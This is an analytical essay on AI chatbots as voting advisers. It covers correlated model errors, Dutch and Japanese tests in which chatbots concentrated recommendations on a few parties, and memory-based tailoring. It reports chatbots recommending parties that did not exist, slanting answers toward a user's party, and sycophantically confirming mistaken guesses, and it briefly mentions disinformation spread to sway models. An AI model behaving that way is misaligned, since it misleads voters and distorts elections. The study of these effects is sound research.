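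A small correlation between voters is enough to cause the problem. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates the opinion-leader model into ordinary correlation coefficients. If the leader is right with probability *q*, and the average vote is correct with probability *m*, the correlation between any two voters is

*r* = *a*² × *q*(1 − *q*) / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

With 20% of voters following the chatbot, *r* is only about 0.015, which someone comparing pairs of voters over many races would hardly notice. In an electorate of millions, however, the independent errors average out almost completely, while the shared error does not shrink.

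An electorate could in theory use the chatbot's knowledge without this risk. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) proves that voters who can weight signals differently should divide each signal's weight by the number of people who receive it, so that a shared signal counts once. The usual weight for a source is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is 2.2 for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and 0.2 for a voter who is right 55% of the time. The chatbot's advice should therefore count about as much as the independent votes of 11 such voters. If 200,000 people in an electorate of a million follow it, it gets 200,000 votes. Ordinary elections give every ballot the same weight, and users don't know how many other people have received the same answer.

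However, the example is too generous to the electorate because it assumes that voters make no shared mistakes without a chatbot. Suppose instead that in a fifth of races something misleads many voters at once, such as a competent-looking candidate who is bad with money. Each voter has a 45% chance of voting correctly in those races and a 60% chance in the others. Without a chatbot, the majority is wrong in 20% of all races. If 20% of voters then follow a chatbot that is right 90% of the time in both kinds of race, they are numerous enough to decide every race. The majority is then wrong only when the chatbot is, which is in 10% of races.

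So a chatbot that is more accurate than the typical voter may still make elections worse if the majority was already more reliable than the chatbot. Determining whether shared advice improves a treasurer's race would require knowing how often majorities now pick the worse candidate, which is much harder to measure than how often a chatbot gets a fact wrong.

### When voters want different things

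In a contest between parties, the chatbot can give different people different advice, and each piece of advice can be right. Suppose party A is the correct vote for 52% of voters and party B for the other 48%. Let *e*A be the share of A's natural supporters who vote for B by mistake, and *e*B the share of B's who vote for A. Then A receives

52 × (1 − *e*A) + 48 × *e*B

per cent of the vote. The table compares an electorate without a chatbot, in which a quarter of each side votes incorrectly, with one in which a chatbot has reduced errors on both sides but by different amounts.

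| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A's natural supporters who vote for B | 25% | 12% |
| B's natural supporters who vote for A | 25% | 4% |
| Correct votes | 75% | 92% |
| Points A loses to B by mistake | 13.0 | 6.2 |
| Points A gains from B by mistake | 12.0 | 1.9 |
| A's share of the vote | 51.0% | 47.7% |

Both groups vote more correctly with the chatbot, and total errors drop from 25 points to about 8. But party A, which most voters would choose with full information, now loses. The result depends on how many more votes A loses to errors than it gains from them. A loses the election if this net loss exceeds 2 points, and the chatbot raises it from 1 point to 4.3.

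Equal error rates below 50% cannot change the winner in a large two-party electorate. They only shrink the lead, in this example from 4 points to 2. Even a modest difference between the two error rates can then reverse a small lead, so close elections are the ones a mostly helpful chatbot could harm. If A were the correct vote for 60% of voters, it would win with either set of error rates.

Most of what a voter gets from a correct vote comes through who governs, and 52% of voters in the second electorate got the government they would have rejected. One could still reasonably call that electorate better if the point of voting is to express oneself, since more people in it voted according to their values.

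This can happen even if the chatbot's advice favours neither party. In the first column's example, only B's natural supporters might use the chatbot, perhaps because they are younger. If it reduces their errors from 25% to 15% and adds none of its own in B's favour, correct voting rises from 75% to about 80%, but A's share falls from 51% to 46.2%, because A had relied on mistaken votes from B's supporters. A loses if their error rate falls below about 23%. A gap in use between the parties' supporters is plausible, since young Scots were about twice as likely as adults in general to use a chatbot to decide their vote. Testing the chatbot's answers for bias would not reveal this effect, because it comes from who uses the chatbot.

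### Whether voters' errors cancel without AI

All of this depends on what kinds of mistakes voters make now. The hopeful view is often called the miracle of aggregation, and its best-known defenders are the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro. They argued that individual opinions contain a lot of random error that cancels out when polls or elections add them up, so the public as a whole responds sensibly to events and new information. For example, if 90% of voters toss a coin and the other 10% are well informed and prefer A by 60% to 40%, A wins with 51%.

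Larry Bartels tested this argument and the claim that information shortcuts let uninformed people vote as if they were informed in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He used surveys from the six US presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. For each voter, he estimated how politically well-informed people with similar social and demographic characteristics voted, and treated this as the voter's fully informed choice.

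Neither claim held up. Individual voters' chances of choosing a candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about 10 percentage points on average. Much of this difference cancelled out in the national total, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better, than they would have with a fully informed electorate. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels describes the same result by saying that people's actual choices were about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses.

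Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied a similar method to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American election surveys. He simulated how people would answer if everyone were well informed and compared this with their actual answers. The actual answers looked more progressive than the simulated ones on some issues and more conservative on others. Althaus attributes the distortion to the public's low average knowledge and to the uneven spread of knowledge across social groups.

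Uneven knowledge can change a result even if every voter errs independently. In the two-party example, suppose A's supporters are less informed, and 30% of them vote incorrectly compared with 20% of B's. A then gets 46% and loses. A chatbot could help most in this situation. If it lowered the error rate of both groups to 10%, A would win with 51.6%. In the German test, the predicted gains from Gemini's advice were largest for people with little education or interest in politics, so the advice could make error rates more equal if those people use chatbots and follow it.

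Researchers disagree about which party benefits from voters' ignorance. Bartels found that it gave Democrats a small advantage, but Lau and colleagues calculated that Democrats would have gained about 6% of the national vote if everyone had voted correctly. An LSE (2014) blog post also suggests that ignorance hurts Democrats. It reports that American voters who learned where the parties stood moved towards the Democrats by 15% of the scale that measured their attitudes to the parties.

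The sources may disagree partly because they define full information differently. Lau and colleagues took people's opinions as given, and the LSE post is also about matching people to parties based on their existing preferences. Bartels's method lets opinions change, because it compares people with different levels of knowledge regardless of what they believe. Learning about the parties could therefore help Democrats even if learning about policy helped Republicans. This is only a guess, since the studies also cover different years and use different methods.

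Researchers also disagree about the size of the distortion. Some later simulations that extended Bartels's method found that greater knowledge changed few votes, that these changes largely cancelled out, and that knowledge affected elections mainly by raising turnout. Another comparison of similar people found that the poorly informed voted much like the well-informed in the United States, but not in Mexico.

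Still, human errors are unlikely to cancel exactly. If incumbents do receive almost 5 points more than informed voters would give them, a chatbot with a 2-point tilt in some direction could easily improve the choices of people who follow it. But it might also reinforce the incumbent's advantage, because the press writes more about officeholders.

### Whether several chatbots count as several advisers

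Voters do not all use the same chatbot, which ought to reduce the danger. In the treasurer's race, suppose the 20% of voters who follow advice are split equally among three chatbots, each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If one chatbot is wrong, 57% of all votes are still correct. If two are wrong, 50.7% are. The worse candidate wins only if all three are wrong, so the risk falls from 10% to 0.1%. Goodin and Spiekermann similarly note that the influence of many uncorrelated opinion leaders will largely cancel out.

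The benefit depends on that independence, and tests of language models give little reason to expect it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs. As chatbots improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more similar.

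*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

These agreement rates partly reflect how people write exams. A good multiple-choice question has one tempting wrong answer, which human test-takers also tend to choose. In a two-candidate race there is only one wrong answer, so two chatbots that are both wrong must agree. For elections, what matters is whether they are wrong in the same races.

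Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured something closer to this. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Kohli recorded on which of 1,000 items each model was wrong and calculated the average correlation between the models' errors, which was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

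*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine models were thus equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more would not help much, because with this correlation any number of models would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

The right answer in this test was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. In some of the shared errors, the models may have read a sentence differently from most people. But correlations were similar on two other sets of sentence problems and on a task where models chose the better of two responses.

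Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions were correct. In their model, each vote depends partly on a factor that all the voters share. However many voters there are, the majority is still wrong with probability

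Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*r*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *r* is the correlation between the models' underlying judgments. Between models from different families, *r* was about 0.6 on average. If each model is right 80% of the time, an unlimited number of them would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model alone. (This *r* is not on the same scale as Kohli's.) Asking one model the same question repeatedly was close to useless, since the typical correlation between its answers was almost exactly 1.

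If Kohli's correlation of 0.39 applied to the three chatbots in the treasurer's race, all three would be wrong together in about 3% to 4% of races, depending on how the correlation arises. The risk would be 10% with one chatbot and 0.1% with three chatbots whose errors were independent. No one has measured this correlation for advice about county treasurers. It could be higher there, because different chatbots may find the same two articles in the local newspaper.

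*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers act on advice, and concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk in such markets. An employer that overlooks the best applicant can still hire a good one, and another employer may hire the best. An election for treasurer, by contrast, fills only one post. The shared error does not change the result below the threshold, but just above it everyone gets the wrong treasurer.

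A careful voter might ask several chatbots before deciding. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions, such as whether an offender would reoffend, before and after seeing advice from three or five AI systems. Advice from three systems usually improved accuracy, whether or not the systems agreed. Advice from five improved accuracy when four agreed, but not significantly when they split almost evenly.

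The majority view among chatbots can be reliable even when they disagree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that splits become more common as people consult more advisers, even when all the advisers are good. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent on 61% of questions.

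Agreement among chatbots is weaker evidence that they are right when they tend to make the same errors. If three independent chatbots that are each right 90% of the time name the same candidate for treasurer, the voter can be 99.9% sure that they are right. If their errors are as correlated as those in Kohli's test, the voter can be only about 95% to 97% sure.

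## Tests in which different chatbots favoured the same parties

Researchers can measure how far chatbots from different companies favour the same parties by asking them all to advise the same invented voters. The Dutch data protection authority did this before the parliamentary election of October 2025, and Miyazaki and Hall did it during Japan's general election of February 2026. In both countries the chatbots recommended mostly a few parties, but only the Dutch test had a known right answer for each voter.

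### The Dutch test

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gave invented voter profiles to four well-known chatbots, as described in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). It used policy statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas to build profiles whose opinions fitted those of particular parties. A profile for the Christian Democrats (CDA), for example, would agree and disagree with the statements much as the CDA does. The authority asked the chatbots for the three parties that best suited each profile, then compared the answers with the party the profile was built to match.

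In the test of four chatbots reported in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of Greens and Labour, came first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. If all four gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged roughly 48%, so that chatbot alone does not explain the result.

The profiles represented parties rather than the electorate, so the two parties' combined 36% in opinion polls (20% and 16%, according to GMA Network's *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*) is the wrong benchmark. Fifteen parties held seats in parliament, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). If the authority built equal numbers of profiles for each, an accurate chatbot would have put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first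 only about 13% of the time. Real voters are not spread evenly over the parties, so the 56% also does not predict what share of real users would get these two names.

The chatbots mostly matched left-wing progressive profiles with GroenLinks-PvdA and right-wing conservative ones with the PVV, and they almost never recommended parties in the political centre. The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) lists four parties that the chatbots hardly ever put first, even for profiles that matched them: the CDA, the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK, which campaigns for minorities.

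Such errors could leave the balance between left and right almost unchanged. A left-wing voter who is recommended GroenLinks-PvdA instead of a smaller left-wing party would still be voting for the left, and most of Gemini's German errors also stayed within a bloc. But the centre parties would lose votes to both left and right, and a government in a 15-party parliament usually needs some of them.

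Some of the mismatches may come from the questionnaires used as benchmarks, since StemWijzer and Kieskompas gave the same sample of citizens quite different advice in 2006. But this is a poor explanation for the CDA's result, because a chatbot that almost never names a party for a profile built on that party's own positions is making a mistake under any reasonable matching rule. The authority could not trace the cause because the companies do not disclose enough about how their models produce answers.

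Young voters would be the most exposed to these mistakes. In the Dutch survey that found 10% of citizens likely to ask an AI tool for advice, the share was 17.2% among people aged 18 to 34, 8.4% among those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% among older people (University of Amsterdam, 2025).

### Local parties in the Netherlands

The authority repeated its test before the municipal elections of March 2026. On 12 March, according to the headlines on NL Times' *voting aid* page, it warned that chatbots ignore local parties, which run in a single municipality and have no national organisation. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the email provider Beeble, reports second-hand that five chatbots named a specific local party in under 1% of their recommendations. If that is right, the chatbots almost entirely left out a whole class of candidates. All chatbots have this difficulty because far less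 text exists about a party in one town than about a party in parliament.

The same elections also showed that a new product can have the weaknesses of the existing model it uses. An amateur website, keus.nl, used Claude to produce voting advice for individual municipalities. *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and the interior minister's answers, discusses reports from Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen that AI voting aids had recommended parties that were not running or did not exist. An internal memo, *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026), adds that some of the aids' questions concerned matters a municipal council does not decide. The maker of keus.nl took the site offline, calling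 it an interesting experiment with too many faults.

### The Japanese test

Miyazaki and Hall ran their test during the last week of Japan's campaign. They used five models from three companies: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which searched the social network X as well as the web. They sent 1,100 distinct profiles to each model on five or seven days, making 36,300 requests in total.

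Each profile gave the voter's sex, one of 11 regions, and an urban or rural home. Of every 25 profiles, 24 also included an opinion on the issue that mattered most to the voter. The researchers wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion on each of 12 issues. The prompt told the model to search the web, check the latest news and choose one of eleven parties for the proportional vote, in which people vote for a party instead of a candidate.

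The advice depended mostly on the opinion the voter stated. The voter's sex changed the governing Liberal Democratic Party's share of recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while a single opinion could change the Communist Party's share by almost 100. The table shows how many percentage points some left-leaning opinions added to or subtracted from the Communist share, compared with profiles that stated no opinion.

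| Opinion in the profile | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok, web | Grok, web and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 | +98 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | +57 | +67 | +85 | +91 | +92 |
| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 | +100 |
| Replace nuclear power with renewables | +75 | +28 | +32 | +91 | +67 |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | +9 | +48 | +44 | +28 | +46 |
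| Build cooperation with China | +1 | +60 | +42 | 0 | +1 |
| Cut the consumption tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 | 0 |
| Accept more foreign workers | +1 | −7 | +6 | −1 | 0 |

On nine of the twelve issues, a left-leaning opinion made all five models more likely to recommend the Communists. The models had no general preference for the left, since when the voter gave no opinion, none recommended the Communists more than 7.3% of the time, and GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the Liberal Democrats 41% to 50% of the time. Right-leaning opinions on security similarly favoured the Liberal Democrats. A voter who wanted to amend the constitution was 50 to 68 percentage points more likely to be advised to vote for them. As in the Netherlands, one party on each side received many of the recommendations. Team Mirai and the right-wing Sanseito, which both did well in the election, were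 recommended too rarely.

Miyazaki and Hall compared the parties' positions on these issues using a questionnaire by the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun and summaries of the manifestos. Wherever the Communists took the left-leaning side, at least one other party did too, usually the Social Democrats and often Reiwa Shinsengumi, a left-wing populist party. All three opposed changing the constitution, for example. Grok recommended the Communists almost every time, whereas an even split among the three would have given each a third of its recommendations.

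When a chatbot recommends the Communists to a voter who wants to keep the constitution, the answer counts as correct by the measure of congruence, because the party agrees with the voter. The distortion appears only across many answers. A chatbot could give thousands of people a party that fits the view they stated, yet almost never recommend two other parties that fit equally well.

Some of the advice was clearly a poor match. The Social Democrats and the centre-right Innovation party had agreed that Japan should strengthen its relations with China, while the Communists had answered "neither". GPT-5 Mini and Gemini still recommended the Communists to many pro-China voters. GPT-5 Mini also made a mistake that helped the right. For voters who wanted more foreign workers, it raised the Liberal Democrats' share by 72 points, although that party had answered "neither" on the issue and three others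 had leaned towards accepting more workers. The voter profile mentioned companies going bankrupt for lack of labour, and the model may have associated that argument with a party close to business.

Five weeks after the election, Miyazaki and Hall tested the companies' flagship models, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With web search on, left-leaning opinions raised the Communist share by 39 to 60 points on average, close to the 29 to 60 points for the earlier models. The concentration therefore persisted in stronger models and also appeared in a fourth company's product. These figures are rougher, because the test used only 100 profiles per model and web searches could by then return news of the election result.

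### Whether open party websites are the cause

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the concentration to which sources the models could access. AI companies use programs called crawlers to fetch web pages for their models, and a website's owner can publish a file, robots.txt, asking crawlers to stay away. Japan's newspaper association said in 2025 that major papers had done this, and it called on AI companies to respect it. The Communist Party keeps its whole website open to crawlers, including its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*. A model searching for election news may therefore get its information about the issues from the party.

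The links in the answers partly support this account. Party websites were the most common type of source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, television in 25.0% and national newspapers in 12.9%. Most of the party links led to the Communists' site. Each version of Grok also cited that site second or third most often.

A separate experiment tested whether models can tell party material from journalism. The researchers gave four models 30 web addresses, 100 times each, and asked them to label every address as news or public relations. The models almost always recognised newspapers and broadcasters, but in some conditions they labelled certain party pages as news nearly every time. *Akahata* is hard even for people to classify, because it has a masthead, signed editorials and ordinary news reports. Its article on Donald Trump's endorsement of the Japanese prime minister looked much like those of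 commercial outlets.

Other results in the same study do not fit the explanation well. Grok cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, in 48.0% of answers with web search alone and 41.2% with X added, so it evidently had access to them. Yet on many issues Grok moved towards the Communists more than any other model. Adding X to its sources changed no party's overall share by more than 2 points, and the Communists' share fell by one point. If sources determined the advice, adding such a large one should have made more difference.

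The runs without web search are the most direct test. In March 2026 the researchers gave four of the original models the same profiles with and without search. Without it, the pull towards the Communists became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed the same or grew slightly in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. Among the flagship models, switching search off changed the effect of left-leaning opinions from 56 to 60 points for GPT-5.4, from 46 to 40 for Grok 4.20 and from 43 to 42 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 96 of 100 requests without search, so it adds no evidence either way.

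Search results therefore probably explain part of the concentration in two models, one of which, GPT-5 Mini, also cited party sites most. They cannot explain most of it in the other five. The study's supplement acknowledges that the pattern looks like a feature of the models themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which claims more firmly that the Communists' open website is the cause.

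Even with search turned off, the party's open website could affect a model's answers through its training text. A party newspaper that has been free to read online for years may have supplied more of that text than newspapers behind paywalls. Testing this would require training two models, one with the party's pages and one without.

There are two simpler possibilities. Japanese writing of every kind may link the Communists to pacifism and opposition to nuclear power more often than it links the smaller parties to them, making the Communists the most likely party to be named after such an opinion. The order of parties in the prompt may also have contributed. The prompt listed the eleven parties in what appears to be a fixed order, with the Communists fifth, Reiwa sixth and the Social Democrats ninth. A model that picked the first party that fit would choose the Communists every time, whichever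 company had made it. Shuffling the list would show how much of the effect comes from its order.

### What profiles with one opinion can show

The Japanese profiles are much simpler than real voters. Region and type of home had little effect and sex only a small one, so the 1,100 profiles amount to about 25 politically different people. Asking about them 36,300 times measures precisely how the models treat those 25, but doesn't add variety. The researchers also gave every opinion equal weight, whereas far more Japanese voters may care about prices than about an espionage law. Six parties wanted to permanently cut or abolish the consumption tax, and the models spread their advice on that issue across several of them. The Communists' overall share of recommendations in the test therefore can't be used to estimate their share among real users.

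Real users can also mention several issues, which can help separate parties that agree on one of them. For example, a voter who opposed nuclear power and wanted more foreign workers would fit the Communists better than Reiwa, which took no side on foreign workers. Mentioning more issues would be less useful for separating the Communists from the Social Democrats, because the two parties gave the same answers on the consumption tax, defence spending and foreign workers. A left-wing user who described all of their views might still be about equally close to both, and the chatbot would again have to choose between them.

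The Dutch profiles partly address this weakness. They combined opinions on many statements, and the chatbots still recommended the same few parties for most of them, so a lack of detail cannot be the only reason for the concentration. But the profiles were made to fit parties, and few people could state such a consistent set of opinions. A voter with mixed views might get less predictable advice.

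Both tests measured a model's first answer and involved no conversation. A person in Japan who was given the Communists as an answer might have objected that they would never vote for them, and the model would have had to name another party. But many users may stop at the first answer, particularly in a campaign as short as Japan's.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists speak of algorithmic monoculture when many people rely on the same algorithm for their decisions, much as farmers who all plant the same crop can lose everything to the same disease. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed algorithmic monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using two firms that hire from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants by its own judgment or with a more accurate algorithm. One firm picks first, and the other picks from those who remain.

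If both firms use the algorithm, they follow the same ranking, including its errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that each firm may do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two together may hire worse people than if both had relied on their own, less accurate judgment. This can happen without any disaster or sudden failure, because the firms lose the benefit of a second opinion. The voters who followed one chatbot in the treasurer's race were in a similar position.

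The Dutch and Japanese results suggest that competition between companies does not guarantee voters a second opinion. Kim, Garg and colleagues similarly found that language models tend to choose the same wrong answers. Different chatbots could give similar election advice because companies train them on much of the same text and their search tools find many of the same pages.

The chatbots' agreement could easily have misled a Japanese voter who consulted several of them to be careful. Suppose she wanted to ban corporate donations and asked GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok with web search. Based on the table and each model's starting share, they would have named the Communists about 92%, 90% and 99% of the time, so all three would have agreed on that party at least 81% of the time. If each had chosen at random between two suitable parties, all three would have named the Communists one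 time in eight. She might reasonably have concluded that no other party fitted her view, when at least one other did.

The models did, however, differ considerably when a profile contained no opinion, and on China only two of the five moved sharply towards the Communists. A voter who consults several chatbots can still catch some errors, but she is less likely to catch those that come from widely shared text, such as the omission of a local party.

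### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to stop general chatbots from giving voting advice. The Dutch authority has called on companies to ensure that theirs don't, because the safeguards they had announced often failed in its test. It advises voters to use tools such as StemWijzer, whose results outsiders can check. A ban like Brazil's would stop chatbots from passing a shared error on to voters as a recommendation, if companies could enforce it.

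Dutch officials could not impose such a ban in March 2026, when the interior minister told parliament that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids. He said the EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems that people use to influence how others vote, which it classes as high-risk, but the Dutch law to implement the act was not ready. According to the authority's report, the European Commission had proposed delaying parts of the act by 12 to 18 months. Existing national law also gave the ministry too little power to regulate general chatbots that people happen to use as voting aids. It turned to persuasion instead, and Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) records talks with Anthropic and OpenAI.

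Blocking advice can leave voters worse off, because bad advice can be better than none. Gemini's advice to German voters, for example, would have improved the match for most of them despite its tilt towards the AfD. An incomplete block may also affect one side more than the other. GPT-5 Mini refused 21.1% of the Japanese profiles with right-leaning opinions and 16.4% of those with left-leaning ones.

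Miyazaki and Hall propose better source selection. A model that identified *Akahata* as a party's newspaper could label it as one for the user, or balance it with the other parties' pages. This seems worth doing whatever caused the Japanese result, because users should know when an explanation of an issue comes from one of the parties. But the runs without search suggest that it would change most models' recommendations very little. It also wouldn't help when two parties match a voter equally well. A voting questionnaire shows both parties next to each other, and a chatbot could do the same if its makers had it list every party that fits.

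Miyazaki and Hall also worry about access to news. Newspapers have legitimate reasons to block crawlers, including copyright, but each one that does leaves party websites and social media with a larger share of what models can read. They want governments to consider the two issues together when making rules on AI and copyright. Publishers could, for example, sell access to their election coverage.

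Some of the blocking is accidental and would be easy to undo. Hartholt (2026), in *Gemeenten blokkeren ChatGPT zonder dat zelf te weten*, reports on a check of all 342 Dutch municipalities by the website AI-Checker.nl. Dozens were blocking assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity without knowing it, mostly because of security settings their website suppliers had chosen. One supplier's setting can hide official information from chatbots in many towns at once. Unblocking those sites would help chatbots find local rules and announcements, but would add little about what local parties stand for.

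Open access also gives parties and others a way to influence the models. If publishing on free websites gets a party recommended, every party has a reason to publish more material that models can use, and the Communists' advantage may shrink as others copy them. The Dutch minister warned of a worse version, in which people spread disinformation to change what language models tell voters. Independent newspapers would help counter both. Researchers could estimate how much by repeating the Japanese test with search limited to newspapers and the party list in random order, which would cost far less than renegotiating access to the press.

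## How answers change with the user, the wording and the model

The voters in the Japanese test were invented, so none had talked to the chatbot before. Many real users have, and ChatGPT can draw on their earlier conversations when it answers. If chatbots answer the same question differently for different people, voters who use them may end up less alike than the Dutch and Japanese tests suggest.

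### Answers in real accounts

Just before the 2026 midterms, researchers at Princeton University compared ChatGPT's answers with and without this memory, with preliminary results given in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. The users installed a browser extension that sent election questions from their own accounts. Some questions were factual, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption. Others named the issue the voter cared about most and asked whom to vote for. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which had used memory.

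The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, because ChatGPT words its answer differently every time. The researchers took the average gap in slant between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the gap between two answers in the same setting. This left 0.12 standard deviations, about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations.

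This effect is small, though individual answers sometimes changed a great deal. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an even-handed answer with memory off, but a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with memory on. The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Most of the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

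The study measures only what memory adds. The question included the voter's stated priority whether memory was on or off, so the result does not capture any tailoring to that priority. Even with memory off, a chatbot can often see the user's name and rough location. Most other tests, including the Japanese one, use the interface that companies sell to software developers, which has no memory of a user and lacks some of the instructions built into the consumer product. Those tests may miss some of the variation that real users get.

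A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart, is documenting what the major AI systems say about elections. Little is known about how this information differs by users' demographics, political identity and location, according to Podimata, quoted in MIT News. In September 2026 the researchers thought it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, according to Hsu's New York Times article *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. They were still developing statistically rigorous ways to analyse the data. Their caution is sensible because a study that compares many kinds of user, question and model will find some large differences by chance. Berinsky did say voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

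### Identity and time in the 2024 campaign

Podimata also worked on an earlier MIT study of the 2024 presidential campaign, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 573 questions to 12 models, all now old, almost every day from July to November. They asked each question in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" in front. The models gave more than 16 million answers, according to Kulp (2025) in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

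Cen and colleagues converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the distance between lists, where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. Answers to the same question were about 0.08 apart on average when users stated different identities. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers varied most with identity and GPT-4's least, while GPT-4o's varied mainly with the user's party.

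These distances measure how much the text changed, which may have little to do with its political slant. When the researchers read some of the answers, they found mostly the same content with different order, emphasis and wording. When a self-described Democrat asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about health care, the answer was that Democrats wanted wider and more affordable coverage, while Republicans often preferred "market-based solutions". A self-described Republican got an answer mostly about Republican priorities, including lowering costs. Neither answer is false, but each would probably leave its reader more comfortable with the party they already supported.

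The answers also changed over time, sometimes overnight. GPT-4o's answers shifted on 2 October, when OpenAI replaced the version behind that name. On 3 September the answers of several Claude and GPT models changed together, and the researchers could not explain why. Rival companies seldom update on the same day, so a change in the researchers' own software might be the cause. Most shifts were mild. In late September, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still declined to predict the vote by income but began to add that poorer voters might lean Democratic.

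Changes in a chatbot's answers over time do little to make voters' errors independent. Most people vote within a few weeks of each other, so most of a chatbot's users get advice from the same version. An update changes the advice for all of them at once.

### Tailoring and flattery

Good advice should differ between people who want different things, so tailoring an answer to a voter's values is legitimate. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot, "I want the city to build more homes, even on my street. Which candidate for mayor agrees with me?" The chatbot should name one candidate to her and perhaps another to a neighbour who wants the street left alone.

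Now suppose she writes, "Lopez is the one who wants more homes, so she's my best choice, right?" If Lopez has voted against every housing plan, a chatbot that agrees is being sycophantic, because it is confirming a mistaken guess. Changing one thing at a time can distinguish sycophancy from adapting to the voter's values. The recommendation may have to change if her values change, but it should stay the same if only her guess about Lopez changes.

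A stated party makes this distinction harder to draw, because "I am a Republican" expresses some of a person's values and also hints at what they would like to read. In the Princeton study, memory changed the slant most in answers about news, such as what had happened at a Trump rally. A voter's values don't affect what happened there, so matching a candidate to those values can't explain the changes. But the chatbot may have emphasised topics the user had asked about before, which isn't necessarily flattery.

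*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) tested how a user's stated identity affects a model's own answers to political questions. The researchers gave six models 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, the German voting questionnaire, and calculated how closely the answers matched each party's. All six models were closest to left-wing and green parties. The researchers then repeated the test with ChatGPT-3.5, opening with an introduction such as "I am Friedrich Merz" and giving the politician's party, sex, year of birth and education. The table shows the results for six parliamentary leaders.

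| Leader's party | Match with that party, no introduction | Match after "I am …" | Closest party after "I am …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 61.6% | 66.3% | Greens (68.9%) |
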